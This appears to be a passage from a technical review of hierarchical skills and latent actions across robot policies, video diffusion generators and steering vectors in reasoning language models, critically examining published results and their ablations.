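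HiLAM then uses the latent skills to train a two-level policy. The high-level policy takes the current image and the instruction and predicts the skill for the current chunk. The low-level policy takes the image and that skill and predicts the short code. Both can learn this from video without recorded actions. After this training, Kim, Pinto and Kim freeze the high-level policy and use robot demonstrations to train the low-level one to output motor commands.

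The cutting rule is not used once the robot is running, because the chunks affect only what the policies learn to predict. The high-level policy predicts a skill at every step, so it can change skills at any moment, even before reaching a subgoal. HiLAM's policy therefore has no termination condition, unlike the controller of Kobayashi and colleagues, which has a learned switch for moving from one subgoal to the next.

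### How much the hierarchy adds

Kim, Pinto and Kim compared HiLAM with BAKU, a flat policy that predicts actions without first choosing a skill. HiLAM did better on all four LIBERO suites. On LIBERO-Long with 10% of the demonstrations, HiLAM succeeded 45% of the time and BAKU 23%. But BAKU seems to have had no video pretraining in this comparison, so the gap could come from the extra video, the hierarchy or both.

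A second set of experiments separates the two by giving the flat policy the same kind of pretraining. These are the success rates on LIBERO-Long, with all the demonstrations:

| Policy | Predicted during pretraining | Human video | Robot video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Short codes | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Flat | Second-level skills | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Two-level | First-level skills, then short codes | 0.89 | 0.90 |
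| Two-level | Second-level skills, then short codes | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Two-level | Second-level skills, then first-level skills | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The best two-level policy beats the best flat one by only three percentage points, with either kind of video. Kim, Pinto and Kim don't report the number of trials or random seeds behind this gain. If they ran 50 trials for each of the ten tasks, as *ReLAP* did, two equally good policies would differ by three points or more about one time in 14. Differences between training runs would make such a gap even more likely. The result also depends on the level of the skills, since the two-level policy did slightly worse than the flat one with human video and first-level skills.

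The two-level policy reached only 0.67 without video pretraining and 0.94 with it. This gain shows that the policy benefits greatly from video, but it is little evidence about the effect of hierarchy. BAKU with all the demonstrations did about as well as HiLAM with half of them (84%). The hierarchy therefore appears to hurt performance without pretraining and to add at most a few points with it.

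It is also surprising that the best result came from human video. These were short clips of people handling objects, and many probably show only one action. If HiLAM's advantage came from learning to divide long tasks into stages, longer recordings should help more. The skills may instead give the policy a useful description of the current movement. Replacing the predicted skill with a random or constant one would show whether the low-level policy depends on it, but none of the published ablations does this.

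*HiMem-WAM* (Sun, Cao et al., 2026) uses the same cutting rule and adds a memory. During training, the policy learns to predict where chunks begin. On the robot, it uses these predictions to decide when to store information about the state of the task, such as the position of an object that is no longer visible. The policy still predicts a skill at every step, not just where a chunk begins.

Pretraining on the codes and skills raised success on LIBERO-Long only from 93.8% to 94.5%, or about four more successes in 500 trials. On two hard tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised success from 15% to 35%, with 40 trials per policy. Sun and colleagues removed the short codes and the skills together, so the comparison doesn't show which helped. A comparison with a flat policy that has the same short codes and memory would test the hierarchy more fairly.

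### Whether the chunks match skills

Kim, Pinto and Kim illustrate HiLAM's chunks with a video of a robot moving a bowl. One chunk covers the movement towards the bowl, the next begins as the gripper picks it up, and a third covers carrying it and putting it down. These divisions look sensible, but a single example can't show how often HiLAM divides videos this well. Sun and colleagues don't compare their chunks with labelled skills either, and instead judge them by whether the robot succeeds.

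Other researchers have made this kind of comparison. *When to Switch* (2026) used 300 simulated robot demonstrations generated by a program that ran scripted skills in sequence, so the time of each change was known. It counted detected boundaries as correct if they fell within three steps of a real one. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) allowed four steps. With tolerances like these, a method can find every real boundary by proposing enough of them. If skills change every 20 steps, a method that cuts every seven steps will find every change to within three steps, but only about a third of its cuts will be correct. A test of HiLAM should therefore count false boundaries as well as missed ones, and compare HiLAM's boundaries with the same number of evenly spaced ones.

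The most detailed results come from *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026). Their method, HiSD, assigns each frame of a recording to a skill by grouping frames that look alike and penalising changes of skill between frames close together in time. It doesn't use latent actions or need recorded ones, but the researchers set the maximum number of skills.

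The tests of HiSD used Craftax, a simple two-dimensional game, and Minecraft. The skill labels came from a program that tracked events such as collecting wood or making a tool, so they are only a substitute for human judgement. The score for each skill is the number of frames that both HiSD and the labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Each discovered skill had to correspond to the same label in every episode.

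| Task | Labelled skills | HiSD's average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax, collecting wood and stone | 2 | 58% |
| Craftax, making a stone pickaxe in a fixed order | 5 | 65% |
| Craftax, making a stone pickaxe in varying orders | 5 | 56% |
| Minecraft, similar skills grouped together | 14 | 33% |
| Minecraft, all skills separate | 44 | 12% |

CompILE, an older method, reached 40% and 29% on the two pickaxe tasks, even though it had the recorded actions and the correct order of the skills. It did better than HiSD on the simplest task, with 74%. All the methods did poorly in Minecraft. One difficulty is that walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone, so a method that groups frames by appearance has to infer the goal from what happens before and after. HiLAM could have the same problem, since its short codes describe visible movement.

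Harvey and colleagues then turned the discovered skills into options. For each skill, they trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions and trained two classifiers to recognise when the skill could start and when it should stop. This required action labels but supplied the termination condition that HiLAM's policy lacks. They also grouped skills that often occurred in the same order into longer routines.

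In Craftax, an agent that chose among these options and routines learned to make a wooden pickaxe within about 30,000 steps, while an agent that chose single actions never succeeded. In Minecraft, the agent with options and routines collected a log in half of its attempts. It always succeeded when its skills came from the correct labels, so HiSD's errors in dividing the recordings probably caused much of the failure.

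## Video generators as a source of subgoals and control signals

A video generator can generate an image of the scene a few seconds ahead, which a robot can use as a subgoal. Given a camera image and the instruction "close the drawer", it produces a clip of the drawer closing, even if its training data contained no motor commands.

Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from video. In a common version, training mixes a real clip x_0 with random noise ε to give x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε, where t runs from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise. The network learns to predict v = ε − x_0, so x_t − t·v is its estimate of the clean clip. To produce a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of several dozen steps. Each step updates all the frames together, and each frame can usually attend to all the others. If the estimate of the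 last frame shows a closed drawer, the model can therefore move the hand closer to the drawer in earlier frames. A model that generates frames in order can't revise an earlier frame to suit a later one.

Robotics researchers use video generators in two ways. Some have the model generate a future image or clip, which a low-level policy then tries to reproduce. Others use the model's hidden states from an early step, without finishing the video.

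### Drawing the future and acting on it

SuSIE (Black et al., 2023) uses a single image as the subgoal. A fine-tuned image-editing model takes the current camera image and the instruction, and generates an image of the scene as it should look a little later. A low-level policy then outputs motor commands to reach the state shown in that image. The policy doesn't have to process the instruction, because the generated image already shows the intended result.

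*Video Prediction Policy* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collects SuSIE's results on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm must carry out five instructions in a row. The robot trains in three versions of the scene and is tested in a fourth. SuSIE completed an average of 2.69 instructions before its first failure, compared with 0.92 for UniPi, which generates a whole clip and infers the actions between its frames, and 0.56 for Diffusion Policy, which goes straight from images to actions. But a goal image doesn't show how to reach the goal, and Hu and colleagues object that generating a clean one makes control slow.

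Li and colleagues address both problems in MoLA, a 2026 system that keeps the predicted future but infers actions from it. Their generator, Stable Video Diffusion, takes a single denoising step, so its predicted frames are rough. Three inverse dynamics models then compare the current frame with a predicted one and output discrete codes for the change. Each model learned to help reconstruct the later frame and a different additional property: depth, object outlines or the movement of points across the image. A network called the action head turns the codes and visual features of the predicted frames into motor commands.

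MoLA completed an average of 4.55 instructions on CALVIN. When Li and colleagues removed the inverse dynamics models and passed the predicted features straight to the action head, the average fell to 4.24. Adding only movement codes raised it to 4.39, a larger gain than from depth or outline codes alone. A single inverse model trained only to reconstruct the image reached 4.31. Much of MoLA's gain therefore came from the training targets beyond image reconstruction.

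On a real robot arm, MoLA succeeded in 73% of trials across four conditions with 50 trials each, compared with 62% for Hu and colleagues' system and 77.5% for π0.5, which generates no video. The robot could make up to 20 attempts in each trial, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt succeeds.

### Reading the generator's hidden states

Hu and colleagues built Video Prediction Policy (VPP), in which the policy reads a video model's hidden states instead of a finished picture. They fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on about 370,000 clips of people and robots handling objects, plus video of the test tasks, and then froze it. At each decision, the model runs once on the current image, the instruction and 16 future frames that consist of noise.

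These states come from the up-sampling layers, in the second half of the network. On CALVIN, VPP scored 3.72 with the states from layer 3 alone, 3.88 with layer 6, 4.29 with layer 9 and 4.05 with layer 12. Combining the layers gave 4.33. Scores varied less with the noise level, from 4.21 to 4.33 across the three settings tested. A second small network condenses the states into a fixed number of tokens, and a diffusion policy turns these into the next ten actions. One pass through the generator takes under 160 milliseconds, so the robot can update its plan seven to ten times per second.

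VPP also did better than SuSIE outside CALVIN, although in these tests Hu and colleagues used their own reimplementation of SuSIE:

| Test | SuSIE | VPP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, 50 simulated tasks | 41% | 68% |
| Real arm, familiar tasks | 56% | 85% |
| Real arm, new objects or backgrounds | 46% | 73% |
| Real robot hand, familiar tasks | 45% | 75% |
| Real robot hand, new objects or backgrounds | 28% | 60% |
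| Real robot hand, using tools | 23% | 68% |

The two systems differ in their generators and training video as well as in what the policy receives, so the table doesn't show that hidden states are a better subgoal than a picture.

### Latent actions from a pretrained generator

Most latent action models train their inverse model from scratch. *DreamX* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video generator with two billion parameters. The generator receives a clip and four learned tokens for each group of four frames. The tokens pass through the network alongside the video and gather information from the frames up to their own, so there is no need to choose a layer to read from. Their final states are the latent actions. The paper doesn't give a noise level for this stage. A second copy of the generator serves as the forward model and has to recreate the clip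 from its first frame and the latent actions, without the instruction.

On LARYBench, the average error in reading robot movements from DreamX's latent actions was 0.17, compared with 0.38 for the best earlier model in the comparison. GeoLAM reached 0.29 on the same benchmark, but it saw only two frames at a time, while DreamX also had the frames in between. Action labels made little difference in a smaller training run, where the error was 0.24 without them and 0.23 with them. This suggests that a pretrained generator can partly replace the labels that other methods need to keep distractions out of their codes.

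These latent actions describe a clip that the model has already seen, so decoding them is no evidence that the generator plans. Each group of tokens also covers only a few frames. For control, Kim and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the generator to predict compressed latent actions from the current image and the instruction. An action head converts the features used for this prediction into motor commands.

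Kim and colleagues tested DreamX on closing drawers with a real two-armed robot. Each trial started with the upper drawer, the lower drawer or both open, and DreamX completed the task in 28 of 30 trials. Their headline success rate of 96.7% for DreamX averages reaching and closing. Mimic-Video, a baseline that generates future video, reached the drawer in 28 trials but closed it in only two. DreamX took 1.5 seconds per decision and Mimic-Video took 28 seconds. The two had different pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to latent actions alone.

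In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced the robot demonstrations of one task, closing the upper drawer, with human videos, and the policy completed the task every time. This is weaker evidence of learning from people than it appears, because the robot demonstrations with both drawers open still included closing the upper one.

### Whether the features describe the future or the present

Hu and colleagues argue that their policy works by following the arm through the predicted future. But a network that can generate realistic video must also represent the present scene well, including where objects are and which ones the instruction refers to. A policy could benefit from that representation without using any prediction.

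To test the value of prediction, Hu and colleagues replaced the generator with other image encoders. The score on CALVIN fell from 4.33 to 1.23 and 1.54 with two encoders designed for robots, even after fine-tuning on the same video. It fell only to 2.58 with a plain image compressor, which had no robot training and did not predict future frames. The large gap between the compressor and the robot encoders shows that something other than prediction can greatly affect the score. A cleaner test would compare a policy that receives only the generator's features for the current frame with one that receives its features for all 16 frames.

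Tests with more denoising steps also don't show whether the policy uses the predicted future or only the present scene. VPP scored 4.19 with two steps instead of one. MoLA scored 4.55 with one step, 4.56 with ten and 4.49 with twenty, while the time per decision rose from 0.13 to 2.3 seconds. Extra steps may add little because the first already contains the rough course of events. However, the generator receives the current image without noise, so a policy that relied only on the present scene would gain nothing from extra steps either.

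In the most direct test, Li and colleagues gave MoLA's inverse dynamics models two copies of the current frame instead of the current frame and a predicted one. The score fell from 4.55 to 4.22, so the robot still completed 93% as many instructions. The prediction could contribute less than this drop, because the models had not trained on pairs of identical frames. It could also contribute more if the action head still received features of the predicted frames.

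Kim and colleagues found a difference of similar size when they stopped DreamX's action head from reading the latent-action features: the average on CALVIN fell from 2.64 instructions to 2.38. But those features come from a large network that has processed the current image, so they may have helped the action head in part by encoding the current scene. On CALVIN, prediction seems to modestly improve policies that already do fairly well from the current scene.

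### When the outcome of a clip is settled

If a generator plans, its hidden states should contain the outcome of a clip before the details appear, and changing those states should change the outcome. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied when the outcome appears, using mazes in which an elf has to cross a grid to reach a gift without falling into a lake. They used Wan2.2-14B, an open video generator not specially trained on mazes, with 40 denoising steps. After each step, they decoded the model's estimate of the clean clip, measured how much movement it showed in each square, and compared this map with the one from the finished clip.

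On four-by-four grids, the average similarity was 0.93 after five steps and nearly perfect after ten. Clips that started from different random noise had a similarity of only about 0.32. When Newman and colleagues added fresh noise to the estimate partway through and let the model continue, the new route differed from the old one by at most 0.25 on the same scale. The early estimates could also predict success. On the small grids, a program that scored them and picked the two most promising clips found a solution 91% of the time, compared with 41% for random picks.

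This shows that the model commits to a route early, but not necessarily that it plans. Noise hides fine detail before it hides the general layout, so diffusion models tend to determine the layout first whatever they are generating. Many of the early routes were also wrong. On ten-by-ten grids, random picks succeeded only 1.8% of the time. The maps add up movement over the whole clip, so they don't show whether the model had determined the order of events.

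The routes were also short, and success dropped sharply at about 12 moves. To solve longer mazes, Newman and colleagues screened the early estimates and started each new clip from the last frame of a successful one, which raised accuracy from 7% to 67%. The last frame then works like a subgoal, but a program given the locations of the lakes and the gift selects which clips to keep.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a slower process in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. They mainly used a version of Wan2.2 fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Its early estimates often showed several solutions at once, such as a robot taking both an upper and a lower route through a maze, and all but one faded over later steps. They saw several routes or overlapping outcomes in 72% of 200 examples, which they interpret as a search through candidate solutions. A simpler explanation is that a generator trained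 on squared error, like LAPO's policy, averages the outcomes that are still possible, so two faint routes may only mean that neither is yet more likely given the noise.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the whole partly denoised clip with noise at a single step, which cut the score on a reasoning benchmark from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage. They conclude that the reasoning happens across denoising steps, not from frame to frame. The comparison is uneven, because the first intervention wipes out every frame and the second leaves all the others intact. The second result does support the idea that frames constrain one another, since the model could restore a damaged frame from its neighbours. The model was most sensitive to noise around steps 20 to 30 of 50, considerably later than the point at which Newman and colleagues found the route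 settled. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which figure is more typical.

Other recent papers also rely on the idea that what happens in a video is settled early in denoising, but they test it less closely. *CtrlWAM* (2026) reports from a preliminary inspection that the action implied by a generated robot video stabilises while the video is still very noisy. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) stops denoising early and reads answers, such as maze paths, from the rough estimate of the video. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) places motion planning in the first 10% of denoising steps and devotes 90% of its fine-tuning to them. *ViDecide* (2026) also shifts training towards high noise, where the model has to infer what happens next because the noise hides most of the answer.

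There is little evidence that altering hidden states changes the outcome. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching on a model that had to pick out one of two objects on a blank background. They ran the model on two arrangements of the objects and, at the first denoising step, replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from the other run. Swapping the state at a single layer between about the 15th and the 35th of 40 could make the model pick the other object, and the effect peaked in the middle layers for all ten pairs of categories they tried. The generator therefore uses its hidden states at the first step to select a target, but the experiment doesn't show that it also plans how to reach it.

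In a less targeted intervention, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states of layers 20 to 29 over three runs with different starting noise, again at the first step. This raised the benchmark score from 0.685 to 0.716, but averaging over six runs lowered it to 0.675. Averaging doesn't insert any particular plan, so these results are weak evidence about whether the hidden states contained one.

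A stronger test would use two clips of the same maze in which the elf takes different routes to the gift. Researchers could copy the hidden states from one run into the other at an early step and check whether the elf switches routes and still avoids the lakes. Repeating the swap at later steps would show when the model stops relying on those states to choose the route.

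## Switching on reasoning behaviours inside language models

Few experiments have changed a video generator's output by altering its hidden states, but researchers have often done this with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Partway through a geometry problem, a reasoning model might write "Wait, I assumed that angle was a right angle", abandon its calculation and try another method. Backtracking like this takes many words, as does testing an idea on an example or setting a subgoal, such as finding a triangle's height first.

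These behaviours are candidates for extended actions because each governs a run of tokens, begins at a suitable moment and ends when it is complete. They are also more general than a planned rhyme word. A model can backtrack in thousands of problems, using different words each time, so a fixed steering vector that triggers backtracking in all of them can't be supplying the words.

### Vectors for backtracking and uncertainty

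Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for such vectors in three small reasoning models. DeepSeek made these models by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1.

The models solved 500 tasks in areas such as logic, probability and lateral thinking, and GPT-4o labelled the passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the labelled passages and subtracted the average over all the text. They included the token just before each passage because the model's prediction at that token determines whether the behaviour begins.

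To pick a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector u would change the model's next prediction:

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the hidden state, and L measures how much the predictions change. This approximation, called attribution patching, uses the gradient instead of running the model separately for each patch. The vectors had the most effect in the middle layers, such as layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model.

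On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased the share of text in which the models backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested examples, and subtracting them reduced it. The models therefore have directions that control how much of each behaviour they produce. But a larger share of backtracking could come from more episodes or from longer ones. The researchers also kept the vector on throughout, so the test doesn't show that a model can start an episode and finish it unaided. It also doesn't show where the behaviour came from, since the distilled models had already trained on R1's backtracking.

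### A base model guided by a reasoning model

Several of the same researchers then asked whether a base model, one not trained to reason, can already perform these behaviours. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and a reasoning model decides when to steer it. They built the hybrid in three stages.

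1. **Sorting the behaviours.** They collected 430,122 sentences written by reasoning models and trained a sparse autoencoder on the average hidden state of each sentence. They gave it only 5 to 50 features, so it had to sort the sentences into a few broad categories. Another language model named the categories, with titles such as "Planning Next Steps" and "Numeric Calculation Steps".
2. **Training the vectors.** For each category, they chose 2,048 typical sentences that the base model found improbable. They then optimised a vector that made these sentences more probable when added to the base model's hidden states, about 37% of the way through the network. They also trained a general "bias" vector on random stretches of reasoning, to capture habits such as writing in the first person. The base model's weights stayed the same.
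3. **Steering the answer.** As the base model writes, the reasoning model reads the same text. The autoencoder acts as a classifier, using the reasoning model's hidden state to pick the category needed next, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model. It tries several strengths and keeps the token that the reasoning model finds most probable.

They tested the hybrid on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder competition problems of MATH500. The gap recovered is the hybrid's improvement over the base model, divided by the reasoning model's improvement over the base model. These are the results from October 2025:

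| Base model | Reasoning model | Benchmark | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 83.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% | no gap | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 37.8% | 63.4% | 83.4% | 56.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 90.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 64.7% | 6.5% |
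| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GSM8K | 92.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 57.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH500 | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH500 | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH500 | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 8.5% |
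| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH500 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

The best result, 91%, is impressive for a method that steers about one token in eight. The high percentages for the larger models on GSM8K mean less, because the gaps there were only two to four points. Qwen2.5-32B scored 59.4% in one MATH500 test and 63.4% in another, so differences of a few points may be noise.

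### How much depends on the timing

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models mainly learn when to use abilities that their base models already have. They tested this on MATH500 with the most successful model pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, by removing or randomising parts of the method. The bias vector alone reached 76.8%. Adding a randomly chosen category vector at each token gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random directions gave 77.2%.

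The bias vector alone therefore recovered 58% of the gap, without any choice of which behaviour to use. Using the right category at the right moment added about seven more points. That supports the claim about timing, but most of the improvement came from making the model write more like a reasoning model in general.

The reasoning model may also contribute more than timing, because it reads the partial answer at every step and chooses among the tokens that different strengths produce. Venhoff and colleagues argue correctly that 15 vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, but these choices can also add information. With the six strengths used for Qwen2.5-32B, each choice can convey up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. For the smaller models, the hybrid tried 50 combinations of strength and number of earlier tokens to steer, which allows up to 5.6 bits. Most combinations probably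 produce the same token, so the real figure is lower. Still, widening the search to all 50 combinations raised the Llama hybrid from 54.6% to 63.4% on GSM8K, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen hybrid from 69.4% to 74.6% on MATH500. A useful control would let the reasoning model choose among several tokens sampled from the base model without any vectors.

A revised version of the paper changes both the method and the result. It trains the vectors on tokens where the base model's top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote. A small network sets the strength of each vector from the base model's hidden state, so the hybrid no longer needs to search over strengths. The revision also adds four models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

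The new hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap to models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% of the gap to distilled ones. They also steered fewer tokens in the first group, 5% to 12% on average compared with 12% to 24%. The original paper had suggested that distillation, too, might mostly teach a model when to use what it already knows. The revised figures make that unlikely. A distilled model seems to acquire abilities from its teacher that a few vectors can't draw out of its base model. (The revision classifies QwQ-32B, the source of the 91% figure, as trained by both methods.)

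The revised comparison also has a weakness. The reasoning models were told to work step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only the question. A better prompt alone might therefore have closed some of the recovered gap. In the original tests, the base models were also told to work step by step.

### A signal that the base model doesn't act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, reached a different conclusion about backtracking. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it by distillation. The reasoning model wrote answers to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked where the answers backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these answers and computed a steering vector from each model's hidden states at layer 10.

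Their vectors came from positions 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and worked better than vectors taken from the backtracking itself. The two models' vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack far more, about as much as adding its own vector did. Adding either vector to the base model never made it backtrack. The paper concludes that the base model already represents something related to backtracking, and that training in reasoning connects this representation to the behaviour.

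When Ward and colleagues passed the vector directly through the output layer, it didn't raise the scores of words such as "wait" or "but", so it didn't work simply by making the model output "wait". Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem had much less effect on backtracking, as did general disturbances, though random noise also increased it somewhat.

The direction is an effective steering vector, but what it represents is less clear. It was active through much of the text, including many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it wasn't active, so it is a poor probe for backtracking. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

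Their measure was also crude, because they counted how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared. They read the flagged sentences and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o confirmed a smaller share, which fell to 48% under strong steering. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from the model using these words more often without changing its approach.

### Whether the results conflict

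Both groups used text written by reasoning models. Ward and colleagues averaged hidden states to find a direction that tends to accompany backtracking, while Venhoff and colleagues optimised their vectors to find any direction that makes the base model produce the reasoning model's sentences. The first kind of direction could have no effect on a base model even if the second kind does, so the failure of one vector doesn't show that every vector would fail.

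Optimising a vector to trigger a reasoning behaviour makes success easier to achieve, but also harder to interpret. The trained vector might directly raise the probability of "Wait". The base model was trained on plenty of text in which a correction follows that word, so it could write the rest by itself, even if it had no internal state of its own that starts a correction. Passing the optimised vectors through the output layer, as Ward and colleagues did with theirs, would help to test this.

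The two groups also measured different things. In one published example, a steered Qwen2.5-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. It first concluded that the answer was 1, then wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer, 17, which the unsteered model failed to find. This looks like backtracking, but a count of "wait" and "hmm" would not include it. The six categories that triggered steering in this answer included calculation, breaking down the problem and generating candidate answers, but not backtracking, so the base model may have corrected itself as an indirect result of other steering.

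Llama-3.1-8B allows the closest comparison because it is the only base model that both groups used. On MATH500, where the reasoning model was 52 points better, the original hybrid gained only 1.8 points. It did much better on GSM8K, but no ablation shows whether that came from particular behaviours or the general bias vector. The results therefore don't directly contradict each other, and both suggest that this base model is hard to turn into a reasoner by steering.

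Venhoff and colleagues and Ward and colleagues disagree about what training adds. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the base model can already produce the behaviour but doesn't use it at the right times. Ward and colleagues found almost the reverse, that the base model has a signal that appears shortly before backtracking but doesn't respond to it. Both could be partly right, since their evidence covers different behaviours and models. To settle the question for backtracking, researchers could optimise a vector for that behaviour alone and add it to a base model at the start of one sentence, without using the bias vector or the reasoning model. People would then judge whether the model abandons its approach and follows a new one.

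### Adding a choice by further training

Other researchers have trained a language model to accept a small set of choices instead of looking for existing ones. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, added two small networks just before the output layer of a distilled reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained only 1.56% of the parameters. During training, an encoder sees the hidden state h and the correct next token, and picks one of ten codes, z. A decoder turns the code into a change in the hidden state:

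h̃ = h + D(z, h)

The output layer then predicts the next token from h̃. This is much like a latent action model for video, with the next token in place of the next frame. When the model is in use, the next token isn't available to the encoder, so a third network, the policy, predicts the code from h alone.

On olympiad-level maths problems, an ordinary fine-tuned version of the model got 51% of final answers right. OLLM reached about 70% "under optimal latent selection", which Sharma and colleagues call a theoretical limit. An ideal selector gets up to ten attempts at every token, or about 3.3 bits of guidance, so it would improve the score somewhat even if the codes had no consistent meaning. The researchers don't report how many answers were right when the trained policy chose the codes.

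The paper also reports no reinforcement learning over these options. The abstract claims that the small set of choices makes learning from rewards far more efficient, but the policy was trained only to imitate the encoder. The discussion lists reinforcement learning as future work.

Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, did take this step. They built on CoLA, an earlier text system, using models with three and seven billion parameters that converse about images. An inverse dynamics model assigns one of 128 codes to each token, and a "language world model" learns to predict the token from the preceding text, the image and the code. A policy first imitates these codes and then learns from rewards, while the language world model stays frozen.

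Li and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning over ordinary tokens, using four algorithms and two kinds of conversation, role-play and personalised advice. Another language model scored the replies against reference answers. Latent actions raised the average score by about 0.056 for the smaller model, from roughly 0.83 to 0.89, and by about 0.024 for the larger one. The sampled replies were also more varied, which gives reinforcement learning a wider range of replies to learn from, and training took only 8% longer. The benefit was less reliable on unfamiliar data, where the smaller model scored about the same with either method on one of the two test sets.

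The codes may not account for the whole gain, because the new networks also had extra training data. The researchers trained them to learn the codes from 14 million images and a large amount of text, and the paper doesn't describe the same extra training for the token-based models. Without the text-only data, the smaller model's average with one algorithm fell from 0.893 to 0.865, still above the 0.831 it reached with ordinary tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge they don't know what the codes mean.

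### How long one choice lasts

In both systems, each choice lasts for a single token, so OLLM's "options" are options only in the trivial sense that any single action is one. In one of its examples, all ten codes produce "beans" after "adds jelly". In another, the codes produce "big", "large", "huge", "chess" or "square" after "which is like a". Sharma and colleagues point out that one choice can redirect the reasoning, because the start of a phrase is often uncertain and the rest nearly fixed. The same is true of any word an ordinary language model samples.

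The codes of Li and colleagues give the policy fewer alternatives at each decision, but it still makes one decision per token, or about 200 for an average reply. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about 10^1036 possible sequences of that length, compared with about 10^421 sequences of codes. Options in the grid world, by contrast, reduced the number of decisions.

The hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues is harder to classify. Its categories come from whole sentences, but the classifier chooses again at every token and need not keep a category until the behaviour is finished. The low share of steered tokens could mean that brief steering starts a behaviour and the base model completes it, or that the reasoning model corrects isolated words. The most common categories tend to describe short steps. With QwQ-32B on MATH500, for example, the revised hybrid used "Arithmetic Computation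 Steps" for 27% of the steered tokens. Steering only the first token of each sentence would show whether the base model can complete a behaviour on its own.

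## Reinforcement learning over a frozen model's internal subgoals

In December 2025, Kobayashi and colleagues at Google described a controller that changes the hidden states of a frozen model. Each of its choices lasts for many steps instead of a single token, until a learned switch ends it. The controller first learns from recorded behaviour how to direct the model towards subgoals, and then learns from rewards which subgoals to choose.

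### Two navigation tasks

The first task follows the same rules as the earlier grid world example, but has eight coloured squares and four walls on a seven-by-seven grid, with a new random layout each time. The agent has up to 100 moves to complete its list of colours. The colours are numbered 0 to 7, and every list consists of pairs chosen from 0-1, 2-3, 4-5 and 6-7. The researchers count each pair as one subgoal.

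In the second task, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant crosses a four-by-four grid with four colours and one wall. A policy sets the torque on the ant's eight joints at each step, for up to 500 steps. The attempt ends if the ant enters the wall or falls over. Here each single colour is a subgoal.

For each environment, the researchers recorded experts working through 16 lists of three subgoals. In the grid, they computed the shortest routes directly. For the ant, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, with extra hints about the route. The recordings contain observations and actions but no rewards, subgoals or lists.

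The test list is longer, with six subgoals in the grid (0-1, 2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 0-1, 2-3) and four for the ant (0, 1, 2, 3). None of its transitions between subgoals occurs in the training lists. After 0-1, for example, the recorded agents go next to 4-5 or 6-7 but never to 2-3.

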